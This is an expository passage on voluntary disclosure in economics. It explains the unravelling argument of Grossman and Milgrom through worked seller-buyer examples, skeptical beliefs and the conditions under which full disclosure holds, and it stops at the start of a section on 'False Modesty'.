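# Unravelling in Voluntary Disclosure: Why a Seller Who Cannot Commit Reveals What She Knows

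## Sellers, buyers and information that can be checked

In economics, voluntary disclosure means revealing private information that no rule requires one to reveal. In the standard case, a seller knows the quality of her product and the buyer does not. She may tell him as much or as little as she likes, but she cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a seller of poor goods cannot profit from the buyer's ignorance by keeping quiet, because a rational buyer reads silence as bad news, and that the seller therefore ends up revealing what she knows. Economists call this process unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two of the conditions it depends on, which are that disclosure costs nothing and that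 the buyer knows the seller is informed.

### The lemons problem

Disclosure matters because markets can work badly without it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a defective car). Someone who buys a new car does not know whether it is good, but after driving it for a while she has a fair idea. If she then sells it, she knows more than any buyer. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a lemon, so both must sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. The owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth and may decide to keep it. That lowers the average quality and therefore the price, which gives the owner of the next-best car a reason to keep hers.

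In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5. They are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who will not pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars still on offer withdraw them. At any price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only 0.75p on average to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

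The damage is often milder than that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize for Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, has a version with only two qualities. Suppose half the units are low quality and worth 20 to buyers, and half are high quality and worth 80. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 50. A high-quality seller who values her own unit at 60 leaves the market. One who values hers at 40 stays, but she gets at most 50 for something worth 80 to buyers. The unravelling argument starts from this second kind of loss, where a good seller sells at an average price.

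### Talk, signals and proof

The obvious way for a seller with a good product to set herself apart is to say that it is good. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, that wants to put a worker, Sally, in a demanding job if she is able and in an undemanding one if she is not. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her when she reports her ability.

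If the demanding job instead pays better, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability even if hers is low, so the claim conveys no information. Rayco is left with its initial estimate, which in the example is fifty-fifty, and does best to give her the undemanding job, because misplacing an able worker costs it less than misplacing a less able one. If Sally is able, she loses out much as the owner of the good car does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an intermediate case, in which the sender's interests partly agree with the receiver's, and finds that she reports only a broad range containing the truth.

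A seller who wants the highest price she can get is in Sally's second situation. Sobel (2007) gives the general reason in *Signaling Games*. If two messages led to different prices, every seller, good or bad, would send the one that brings the higher price, so only one price can prevail.

A seller can also reveal her quality by doing something expensive that a worse seller would not find worth copying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic account of this costly signalling. An employer cannot tell workers with a productivity of 1 from workers with a productivity of 2, but he can observe their education. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left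 with 0.5, so she prefers no education and a wage of 1. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units is left with 1.25, which is better than 1, so she studies. The employer's rule sorts them correctly, as would any required level between 1 and 2. The rule works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

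Signalling can still leave both groups of workers worse off. In Spence's example, education does not make anyone more productive. If the two groups are of equal size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive are left with 1.25 after paying for their education.

Verifiable disclosure needs neither shared interests nor wasted effort. The seller simply shows the buyer something that he, or somebody else, can check.

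### What a seller can prove

A claim can be verifiable even if the buyer checks it only after the sale. In Grossman's examples, a diamond seller states the stone's weight in writing and promises to take it back if an objective party finds that it weighs less, and a seller of oranges states that there are ten in the box, which anyone who opens it can count. Checking after the sale is enough because a seller who knows she will be held responsible for a false statement gains nothing by making one. If checking is free, any honest seller will also be willing to guarantee what she says, so a buyer can treat a claim without a guarantee as if she had said nothing.

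The statement that a product will "make the buyer happy" is not verifiable, because no third party can determine whether it is true. Grossman applies the same test to doctors. A doctor can document his medical school, his class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him, but he cannot document that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because that claim contains nothing definite to check.

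A seller who cannot lie can still be vague. Grossman allows the owner of a one-ounce diamond to say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or to say nothing, but not to make a false claim, such as that it weighs two ounces. Similarly, Milgrom's salesman may report or conceal each of several pieces of data about his product, but he cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or because an advertising law forbids it.

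The usual formal definition of a verifiable message is a set of possibilities that includes the true one. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) still uses this definition, crediting Milgrom and John Roberts. "Exactly one ounce" is a set with one member. "At least half an ounce" is a larger set, and silence amounts to the set of all weights a diamond could have. The more possibilities the seller leaves in, the less the buyer learns from the words alone.

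Sometimes a person can prove a minimum but not a maximum. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she has at least the skill she displays, but she cannot prove that she has no more, since the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. This limit does not harm someone who wants to impress.

The assumption that sellers cannot lie also separates two kinds of law. An antifraud law forbids a seller to state falsehoods but lets her stay silent, while a positive disclosure law requires her to state certain facts. Grossman finds the best examples of positive disclosure laws in securities trading, where a company that bids for another's shares must state its purpose in buying them. The usual argument for such laws is that sellers mislead buyers by withholding facts they could reveal at almost no cost. Because Grossman assumes that sellers are truthful, he can ask what a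 duty to disclose adds when lying is already ruled out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, returns to the role of regulation with the examples of a firm that presents its audited accounts to investors and a salesman with a chart of what different furnaces cost to buy and run. If sellers volunteer everything, a disclosure law adds little, at least where information is free to reveal and easy to check.

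### Beliefs and equilibrium

Whether sellers volunteer their information depends on how buyers interpret silence. The seller's type is what she privately knows, here the quality of her product. The buyer's prior belief is the probability he assigns to each type before he hears from her. Both sides know these probabilities.

Once the seller has spoken, or failed to, the buyer revises his belief by Bayes' rule. Write π(t) for the prior probability of type t and μ(s | t) for the probability that type t sends message s, where silence counts as a message. The buyer's revised belief that he is facing type t is then

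β(t | s) = μ(s | t) π(t) / Σ μ(s | t′) π(t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. In words, he asks how often this message comes from type t, as a share of all the times it comes from anybody. Suppose half of all sellers are good and half are bad. The bad ones always stay silent, and the good ones stay silent a quarter of the time. Silent good sellers make up an eighth of the total and silent bad sellers a half, so the buyer who meets with silence should put the chance of a good product at one in five. Before the silence it was one in two.

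To make this calculation, the buyer must know how each type of seller behaves, but that behaviour depends on how he will respond. In equilibrium, the seller sends the best message she can given the buyer's response, and the buyer responds as well as he can given his beliefs. His beliefs must also match what each type of seller does. Spence described such beliefs as self-confirming, because an employer who acts on them, hires people and later sees how productive they are finds no reason to change his mind. The version of equilibrium used in this field is called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that an outcome can satisfy all its conditions and still be implausible.

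If no type ever sends a certain message, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so it does not determine what the buyer should believe if he hears that message. Sobel notes that when sellers cannot lie, the buyer should consider only the types who could truthfully have sent it. A buyer who hears "at least half an ounce" can rule out a quarter of an ounce, but not half an ounce or three ounces. It is harder to say how he should divide his belief among the remaining types, and much of the theory depends on this.

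### A product worth between 0 and 100

Most of what follows uses one example. A seller has a single product whose quality lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely (a uniform distribution). Quality is measured in money, so a product of quality 70 is worth 70 to the buyer. The seller knows the quality, while the buyer knows only the range and the odds. The buyer pays exactly the quality he expects, given what he has seen or heard, as if several buyers had bid against each other until none expected a profit. The seller has no use for the product herself, cannot change its quality, and wants only the highest price. Grossman used nearly the same numbers, with a box that could hold anything from no apples to 100.

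Suppose first that the seller cannot prove anything. The buyer learns nothing and pays every seller the average, 50. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, no seller withdraws from the market, because an unsold product is worth nothing to its owner. But the seller with quality 90 gets 40 less than a fully informed buyer would have paid, and the seller with quality 10 gets 40 more. Announcing that her quality is 90 does not help the better seller, because every other seller would announce the same.

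Suppose each seller has a certificate that states her true quality, which she can show the buyer at no cost or withhold. As long as a silent seller still gets 50, every seller with quality above 50 gains by showing her certificate. The seller with quality 90, for example, gets 90. The seller with quality 30 seems to be in a different position, because her certificate would bring her 30 while silence appears to bring her 50. No law obliges her to show the certificate, so she seems to have no reason to.

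## The unravelling argument of Grossman and Milgrom

The seller with quality 30 has a reason to show her certificate once better sellers show theirs. If everyone with quality above 50 does so, the remaining sellers have quality 50 or less, and their products are worth 25 on average. A buyer who works this out pays only 25 for a product without a certificate, so the seller with quality 30 is better off showing hers.

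### A box of apples

Grossman introduced the argument with the example of a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. She may print that number on the label, a true minimum such as "at least three apples", or nothing.

Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples". Grossman's buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, whereas a trusting buyer might expect 53, halfway between 6 and 100. If the box held seven, the seller could have printed "at least seven", and buyers would have paid more. The same reasoning applies to every larger number up to 100. Only a seller with exactly six apples has no higher minimum that she can truthfully print. A blank label is equivalent to "at least zero apples". A seller with even one apple could have promised more, so the buyer concludes that a box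 with a blank label is empty.

Grossman assumes that buyers pay more for a higher minimum. The conclusion also follows without this assumption, because the seller can always print the exact number. Suppose buyers pay for p apples when they see "at least six". Any seller with more than p apples would print her exact number instead, so no box with that label holds more than p. Since p is also the average number of apples in those boxes, every one of them must hold exactly p. If p were more than six, a seller with six apples would use the label to get the higher price, and the boxes would no longer all hold p apples. So p is six.

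Grossman found the case of competing sellers reasonably obvious, since a good seller whom buyers lump together with bad ones can reveal her quality and get a higher price. He was more interested in a monopolist, because buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has a single seller, such as a patent holder. He also assumed that the seller has no lasting relationship with the buyer, or with anyone the buyer might talk to, so she has no reputation to protect. He chose these assumptions to make the case for hiding information as strong as possible, and found that she still gains nothing by hiding it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), likewise attributes the pressure to disclose to skeptical buyers rather than to competition among sellers.

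### Five qualities

The steps are easier to follow with fewer types, so let quality be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The buyer again pays a price equal to the quality he expects, and each seller has a certificate that she can show for free.

If nobody shows a certificate, the buyer pays the average quality, 3. The sellers with qualities 4 and 5 get more by disclosing, so they do. The seller with quality 3 gets 3 either way and has no reason to disclose yet. But once 4 and 5 have disclosed, the average quality of the silent sellers is 2, so she gains by disclosing. That leaves qualities 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 discloses as well.

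| Sellers still silent | Price of silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

The seller with quality 1 gets 1 whether or not she discloses it. If she stays silent, the outcome still counts as full disclosure, because the buyer knows from her silence that the quality is 1.

Some sellers who disclose end up worse off than if everyone had stayed silent. The seller with quality 2 voluntarily shows her certificate and gets 2, but she would have got 3 if no one had disclosed. By the time she decides, the price for staying silent has fallen to 1.5, so disclosing is her better option. Compared with everyone staying silent, the sellers with qualities 4 and 5 gain 1 and 2, while those with qualities 2 and 1 lose 1 and 2.

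The proportion of sellers at each quality affects the order in which they disclose, but not the final outcome. Suppose that 90% of sellers have quality 5 and 2.5% have each of the qualities 1 to 4. The buyer is at first willing to pay 4.75 for a product without a certificate, so only sellers with quality 5 gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the average quality of the rest is 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 and 4 disclose, and then those with quality 2 do. The buyer ends up paying 1 for a product without a certificate, even though 90% of sellers have quality 5.

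When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the price a silent seller gets halves at each step, from 50 to 25 to 12.5 to 6.25. The seller with quality 10 stays silent until the price reaches 6.25 and then discloses. In the lecture slides *Communication games between managers and market*, Jiang solves the same case, with a manager who wants to sell a firm, without going through the steps. The buyer cannot tell silent managers apart, so they all get the same price. Managers whose firms are worth more than that price disclose and the rest do not, so the price is also the disclosure threshold. But the price must equal the average value of the silent firms, which is half the threshold when values are evenly spread from zero. The threshold must therefore equal half of itself, which is only possible if it is zero, so every manager whose firm is worth more than zero discloses.

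### Grossman's proof

Grossman's general proof covers products with many features, such as a car's speed, comfort and fuel use. He assumes that all buyers are alike and that each wants at most one unit. Each possible quality i therefore has a highest price pᵢ that a buyer would pay if he knew the quality. Grossman numbers the qualities so that p₁ < p₂ < p₃ and so on. He can treat all the prices as different because a buyer would not care which of two qualities he got if both were worth the same to him.

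As before, the seller's message is a set D of qualities that includes her own, so a seller with quality 3 may announce {3} or {3, 6, 7}. Write Dᵢ for the message that the seller with quality i chooses, and P(D) for the most the buyer will pay after message D, given what he then believes. Since she could always have announced her exact quality and received pᵢ, the message she chooses must bring her at least as much:

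P(Dᵢ) ≥ pᵢ for every quality i.

Now suppose that sellers of different qualities choose the same message, and let i be the best of these qualities. The buyer pays the same price for all of them, and because the seller charges as much as he is willing to pay, on average he is exactly as well off as if he had not bought. The qualities differ in value to him, so he gains when the quality is i. The price must therefore be below pᵢ, and the seller with quality i would do better by announcing her exact quality, which contradicts the condition above. So sellers of different qualities send different messages, and the buyer can infer the quality and pays accordingly.

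This is Grossman's Theorem 1, which states that in equilibrium the price equals pᵢ for every quality i. With the five qualities above, suppose that the sellers with qualities 2 and 4 both announced "2 or 4". The buyer would pay 3, so the seller with quality 4 would reveal her quality and get 4 instead. A risk-averse buyer would pay less than 3, which would give that seller even more reason to reveal her quality. Grossman's proof covers this case too, because he compares the buyer's satisfaction and not just the average quality.

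The theorem is about what buyers learn and pay, so sellers may still make vague statements. If every seller with quality q announces "at least q", sellers of different quality send different messages, and the buyer can work out each one's exact quality, as he did with the apples.

Theorem 1 describes what an equilibrium must look like but does not establish that one exists. Grossman proves existence separately by having the buyer assume the lowest quality that a message allows. A seller then gains by stating her exact quality if her message also allows a lower one. Only a seller with the lowest quality in a set has no reason to avoid announcing that set, so the buyer's assumption is correct. Whether he must also assume the lowest quality after messages that no seller sends is a separate question.

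### Milgrom's sales encounter

Milgrom invented the term "persuasion game" for a situation in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing which verifiable facts to present. He meant it to cover courtrooms and regulators as well as shops. His main example is a sale at a fixed price per unit, where the seller earns a commission that rises with the quantity she sells.

The buyer decides how much to buy. His payoff is

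θF(q) − pq,

where θ is the quality of the product, q the quantity, p the price per unit, and F a function that rises with q but more and more slowly. Each extra unit is worth less to him than the one before, and he stops when the next would not be worth its price. The higher the quality he expects, the later he stops. The seller therefore wants him to expect the highest quality possible.

The seller need not know θ. She may have only several pieces of data about the product. In Milgrom's definition, she discloses fully if the buyer purchases what he would have purchased had he seen all the data, so she can omit irrelevant details. For example, if only the sum of two test scores bears on quality, she can report the sum without the separate scores.

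Milgrom first has to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer purchases the same quantity whatever the seller reports. She then has no reason to report anything useful, and since she reports nothing useful, he loses nothing by ignoring her. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on the buyer ignoring even a complete report, which would be against his interest if he ever received one. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter notion, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson. It requires the buyer to form a belief consistent with each report the seller might make, and to buy the quantity that is best for him given that belief.

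Milgrom's Proposition 6 is that the seller discloses fully in every sequential equilibrium of this game. The proof starts from a seller with some particular data x. She could report x exactly, and the buyer would then expect the quality E[θ | x], which is the average quality of products with such data. The report she actually makes must sell at least as much as the exact one. Because the buyer purchases more when he expects higher quality, her report must lead him to expect at least that quality:

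E[θ | her report] ≥ E[θ | x].

This inequality holds whatever her data are. Now average each side over all the data she might have had. In equilibrium the buyer's beliefs match the seller's behaviour, so he may overestimate some products and underestimate others, but his errors cancel out. The left-hand side therefore averages to E[θ], the average quality of all products, and so does the right-hand side. If one quantity is never smaller than another and the two have the same average, they must be equal, except perhaps in cases with probability zero. Outside such cases, the buyer therefore expects what he would have expected after seeing all her data.

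In the five-quality example, the qualities add up to 15. The buyer pays the quality he expects and is right on average, so the five prices must also add up to 15. No seller accepts less than her own quality, because she can show her certificate. The prices are therefore at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and since they add up to 15, they must equal those numbers. If the sellers with qualities 1, 2 and 3 stayed silent and got 2 each, the total would still be 15, but the seller with quality 1 would gain 1 at the expense of the seller with quality 3. A seller can get more than her product is worth only if a better seller gets less than hers is worth, and the better seller can prevent this by showing her certificate.

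Grossman and Milgrom also differ on whether disclosure helps the buyer. Grossman's monopolist always charges as much as the buyer will pay, so knowing the quality makes the buyer no better off on average. Milgrom's buyer pays a fixed price per unit and gains from the information because he can buy more of a good product and less of a bad one.

### Equilibrium without rounds

Both proofs begin with an equilibrium and show that the buyer must then learn everything that matters to him. Neither involves rounds of disclosure, so nobody has to disclose first, and there may be only one seller, who speaks once.

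This matters when quality can take any value between 0 and 100. The price buyers pay a silent seller halves each round but never reaches zero, so some sellers are still silent after any finite number of rounds. The equilibrium argument avoids this problem. If any group of sellers with different qualities, however small, stayed silent at a common price, the best of them would get less than her product is worth, so she would disclose her quality.

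The proofs do not show how people arrive at the equilibrium. They could learn from experience, by opening many unlabelled boxes and finding them empty, but Grossman explicitly does not rely on this. His buyers have never dealt with the seller before, and they judge her silence by asking who would gain from it. For a buyer without experience, the rounds of unravelling become steps of reasoning. With five qualities, he must see that 4 and 5 would disclose, that 3 would disclose because buyers see this, and that 2 would disclose because buyers see that too. A buyer who stops after the first step pays 2 when the seller is silent, so a seller with quality 1 gets twice what her product is worth.

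### Earlier versions

Viscusi (1978) had described the process three years earlier in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*. The three-page note starts from Akerlof's lemons problem and considers how people with above-average goods can have their quality certified instead of leaving the market, using examples from labour markets. Certification, in the words of its abstract, "unravels from the top down". Dranove and Jin credit Viscusi with the first use of the term. The mechanism is close to Akerlof's, since the best members leave a group and lower the price for those who remain. But Akerlof's sellers keep their cars, and the market may collapse, while a seller with a certificate leaves only the silent group and still sells her product.

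Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied disclosure by a company bidding for another company's shares. Grossman presented his 1981 result as a generalization of theirs. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, trace the modern theory of disclosure games to the 1980 paper and the 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

Jiang describes the two 1981 results as independent, but each author knew of the other's work by the time he published, since each cites a 1980 working paper by the other. Grossman refers readers to Milgrom for "a game-theoretic version of the same argument". Milgrom states in a footnote that his argument is "essentially the same" as Grossman's, with a slightly different notion of equilibrium. Viscusi had already described the top-down process. Grossman and Milgrom added a general proof that a single seller who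 may be as vague as she likes still ends up revealing what she knows.

### What the argument assumes

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and call several of them strong. Two of them matter less to the proofs than one might expect. The first is that products differ along a single dimension of quality. Grossman allows any number of features, as long as buyers agree on which products are better overall. But if some buyers prefer sweet apples and others sour ones, it is not clear which apples a seller should be eager to reveal.

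The other assumption is that buyers know how common each quality is. In the five-quality example, the odds changed the steps of the argument but not the outcome. It does matter that buyers know which qualities are possible, and that one seller's disclosure does not change their beliefs about this. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. A manufacturer whose cigarettes are less harmful than others could say so, but doing so would draw attention to the harm that all cigarettes cause, including its own, and might reduce its sales.

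Shishkin and colleagues point to an assumption that is easier to overlook, that the buyer responds to every small improvement in the quality he expects. Milgrom's buyer does, because he can buy any quantity, including fractions of a unit. Shishkin and colleagues consider a buyer who can only buy nothing, the product alone, or the product with an add-on. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. The buyer takes the add-on if he expects a quality of at least 75, and in the simplest version the seller makes a profit only if he does. All sellers with quality above 50 can then send the same message, "at least 50". The buyer expects 75 and takes the add-on. A seller with quality 95 could prove it, but she has no reason to, because she would sell the same thing. Milgrom's proof fails here at its first step, because a vague report can sell as much as an exact one even if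 it leads the buyer to expect a lower quality. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this example, but not the only one.

Apart from this, the argument depends on five assumptions:

- The buyer knows that the seller is informed. Grossman's buyers know that she knows how many apples are in the box. If she might not know, a blank label may only mean that she had nothing to print. Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed an extreme form of this, in which the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the seller has, but did not pursue it.
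- Claims are verifiable. The seller with quality 4 can refuse an average price only because the buyer believes her certificate. It is less clear what happens if certificates are unreliable. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* reports a 1991 argument by De and Nabar that sellers of different quality can then no longer separate fully, and replies that they can, once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy.
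- Disclosure is free. In the last round of the five-quality example, the seller with quality 2 gains only 0.5 by showing her certificate. If showing it cost her 0.6, she would stay silent, and the price of silence would remain at 1.5. Grossman himself warned that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly.
- Every type wants to look better. A seller who preferred the buyer to think less of her product would have no reason to correct him when he underrated it. Competition can have a similar effect. Dranove and Jin describe models with two rival firms in which disclosing quality sets off a price war, and a firm may then prefer to let buyers underrate its product.
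- Buyers reason correctly about silence. If they went on paying 3 for a product without a certificate, the sellers with qualities 1 and 2 would keep quiet and be overpaid. Dranove and Jin suggest that this may be one reason why hospitals do not publish their quality scores, since patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average even when it has disclosed nothing.

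## Why buyers assume the worst, and when there is a worst to assume

If each of the sellers with qualities 1 to 5 states her exact quality, nobody sends the vague message "2 or 4". But the seller with quality 2 could truthfully send it, and she will if the buyer would respond by paying 3. Full disclosure then breaks down. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the buyer would react to messages he never receives. Economists call the beliefs behind these reactions off-path beliefs, because the messages lie off the path that play follows in equilibrium.

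### A belief for every message

Grossman writes the buyer's beliefs as a "rational expectations inference function", which gives the probability that the buyer assigns to each quality after a seller announces a set of possible qualities. If some sellers announce that set, the probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. Otherwise the buyer has to work out which sellers would have had a reason to announce it. If he sees the set {3, 6, 7}, he reasons that a seller with quality 7 would have got more by announcing {7}. Having ruled out 7, he rules out 6 in the same way and concludes that the quality is 3.

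A less pessimistic belief would break the equilibrium. Suppose that on seeing "2 or 4" the buyer allowed a 5% chance that the quality was 4. He would pay 2.10, and the seller with quality 2 would send the message to gain the extra 0.10. Only the buyer's certainty that the quality is 2 deters her. Milgrom states that in every sequential equilibrium of his sales encounter, the buyer draws the least favourable conclusion the report allows, an attitude he calls extreme skepticism.

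Grossman contrasted his model with Spence's 1977 model, in which many sellers offer warranties and consumers know how warranties and quality are statistically related. Grossman's buyer has no such knowledge. The seller avoids vagueness only because of what the buyer would infer about her from a vague statement, which no seller makes. Buyers are also skeptical when the seller first has to find out the facts. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studies a sender who learns in secret. If the receiver gave her claims the benefit of the doubt, she could let the facts behind them get worse without his noticing. In equilibrium he is again as skeptical as possible, and he learns everything she has found.

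Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, in its full version, derives the buyer's belief about an unexpected message from imagined mistakes. Each seller occasionally sends every message open to her by accident, the buyer applies Bayes' rule, and the mistakes then become ever rarer. If the seller with quality 2 mistakenly says "2 or 4" far more often than the seller with quality 4 does, the buyer who hears it will be almost certain that the quality is 2. The definition doesn't specify who makes more mistakes, so it permits skepticism without requiring it. However, *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) shows that if several buyers see the same unexpected message, and each attributes it to a single type, the definition requires them all to choose the same type, whatever else each of them knows.

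Sometimes there is no worst type to assume. Suppose quality can be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end. Every product is worth something, so a buyer who hears nothing must expect some positive quality and pay a positive price. But infinitely many sellers have products worth less than that price, and they would all stay silent to get it, so the buyer's estimate is always too high. Milgrom notes in a footnote that no sequential equilibrium exists in such cases. The problem disappears if the range of possible qualities includes its lowest point, as the range from 0 to 100 does.

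### The buyer who ignores everything

In one equilibrium, the buyer purchases the same quantity whatever the seller reports. Milgrom found this equilibrium unnatural. To see what the buyer loses by ignoring a report, suppose the price per unit is 1 and his payoff from q units of quality θ is 2θ√q − q. His payoff is highest when he buys θ² units. If he ignores reports, he expects an average quality of 3 across the five equally likely qualities, so he buys 9 units from every seller, and no seller bothers to show a certificate.

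If the seller with quality 5 showed her certificate, the buyer should buy 25 units, for a payoff of 25. If he still bought 9, he would get only 21. He never bears this loss, because no seller ever shows a certificate.

Sequential equilibrium rules out this buyer because his purchase must be the best one after every possible report, including reports that nobody makes. Only a seller with quality 5 can show a certificate for quality 5, so no belief could justify buying 9 units on seeing it. The buyer who reads "2 or 4" as 2 is also reacting to a message he never receives, but his purchase is the best one for a belief he could hold.

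### The type nobody wants to pass for

Assuming the lowest quality works because every seller wants the buyer to think her product is better than it is. Milgrom and John Roberts found in 1986 that a sophisticated decision-maker may need information from only one interested party to reach the decision he would make with full information, provided he knows which facts are relevant and what that party wants. If he does not know what she wants, he cannot tell what to infer from her silence.

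The worst possibility can be the highest value rather than the lowest. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura (1990) extended the unravelling argument to games in which several players hold private information. In one of their examples, mentioned by Hagenbach and colleagues, competing firms each know their own production costs. A firm earns less when its rivals think its costs are high, because they then produce more. Rivals who hear nothing from a firm should therefore suspect that it has the highest cost.

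Hagenbach and colleagues put the condition in general terms. One type wants to masquerade as another if she would rather have the buyer convinced that she is that other type than have him know the truth. The worst-case type in a set is a member whom no other member wants to masquerade as. In the set "2 or 4" it is 2, since the seller with quality 4 does not want to pass for 2. Full disclosure can then be an equilibrium, with the buyer attributing each unexpected message to a single type, if and only if two things hold:

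- Every set of types that a seller can prove she belongs to contains a worst-case type.
- Every type has a message of her own that proves a set in which she is the worst-case type.

Sobel's example of a pianist who can prove only a minimum level of skill satisfies the condition on messages. By playing as well as she can, she proves that she is at least that good, and no better pianist wants to be mistaken for her. The condition would fail if she could prove only a maximum. Pianists with skill 1 and 2 could also prove that they are no better than 3, and they would like to be mistaken for a 3.

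The condition on sets allows for senders whose wishes depend on their type. To cover such cases, Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, replaced Milgrom's assumption that every sender wants the same thing with more general conditions. Suppose a seller wants the buyer to believe in a quality 10 points above the true one, and is worse off the further the buyer's belief is from that target in either direction. The seller with quality 40 wants to pass for 50 but not for 90. In the set "40 or 50" the worst-case type is still 40. In the set "40 or 90" neither type wants to pass for the other, so either can be the worst-case type. When the seller's and buyer's interests coincide completely, no type wants to pass for another, and each type only has to send a different message for the buyer to identify it.

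Hagenbach and colleagues show that every finite set of types has a worst-case type, one that no other member wants to masquerade as, exactly when there are no cycles. A cycle is a chain of types in which each wants to masquerade as the next and the last as the first. The search for a worst-case type can start with any member of the set. If another member wants to masquerade as her, the search moves to that member and repeats. Without cycles it never returns to the same type, so in a finite set it must stop, and it stops at a worst-case type. Conversely, the members of a cycle form a set with no worst-case type, because another member wants to masquerade as each of them.

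Several conditions on preferences rule out cycles. One is that every type wants to look as high as possible, as in Grossman and Milgrom. Another is that if one type would gain from raising the buyer's belief from one level to a higher one, every higher type would too. A third is that each type's payoff rises until the buyer's belief reaches that type's favourite level and falls beyond it, and that no two types want to masquerade as each other. Seidmann and Winter's conditions imply the third.

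These conditions ensure that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but other equilibria may exist too. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, finds that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true statement, her payoff always rises with the receiver's action, and the receiver's marginal utility diminishes. The last condition fails when a buyer can choose only among a few actions. Mathis, in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, gives conditions for both existence and uniqueness when the sender can prove only some of what she knows.

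### Two types who envy each other

The smallest cycle has two types. Farrell and Rabin's example, in which Rayco wants Sally in the job that suits her ability, becomes one if we change only what Sally wants. Suppose she prefers the undemanding job if she is able, because she would like a quiet life, and the demanding job if she is less able, because it pays more. She can show a test result that proves her ability or say nothing.

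If Sally reveals her ability, she gets the job she does not want, whichever type she is. If she says nothing and Rayco assumes she is less able, it gives her the undemanding job, which the able Sally wants. If it assumes she is able, it gives her the demanding job, which the less able Sally wants. If Rayco is indifferent between the two jobs, it may toss a coin, which gives each type an even chance of the job she prefers, while revealing her ability gives her no chance. Whatever Rayco believes, at least one type gains from silence, so full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

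In Grossman's proof, the best seller among those who send the same message would do better to reveal herself. The proof fails for the silent Sallys because none of them would gain by doing so. The type who is unhappy with her job would get the same job if she revealed her ability. With the odds and costs of the original example, both types can stay silent in equilibrium. Rayco then gives everybody the undemanding job and never learns who was able.

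If Rayco insisted on seeing the test result, it could place everybody correctly. The trouble comes from allowing silence, the only message both types can send. Hagenbach and colleagues give a similar example with four types, in which adding a message that several types can send prevents full disclosure. Extra messages don't prevent it when there are no cycles.

A cycle does not always rule out full disclosure. Hagenbach and colleagues describe an expert who advises on a choice between two policies. She can prove which policy the evidence favours, but not which one she is biased toward. An expert biased toward A with evidence for B wants to pass for one with evidence for A, and an expert biased toward B with evidence for A wants the reverse. But the decision-maker can also keep the status quo. If he prefers that to choosing a policy at random, and the expert likes it even less than her least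 favourite policy, he can treat silence as equally likely to hide either kind of evidence and keep the status quo. No expert then wants to stay silent. Rayco could likewise refuse to hire a silent Sally, if it would rather hire nobody than guess and she would rather have the wrong job than none.

### Good news that looks bad

In the standard model, every seller wants to look better, and a certificate always helps her do so. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, show that a certificate can make a seller look worse when the buyer has his own information, for instance from word of mouth.

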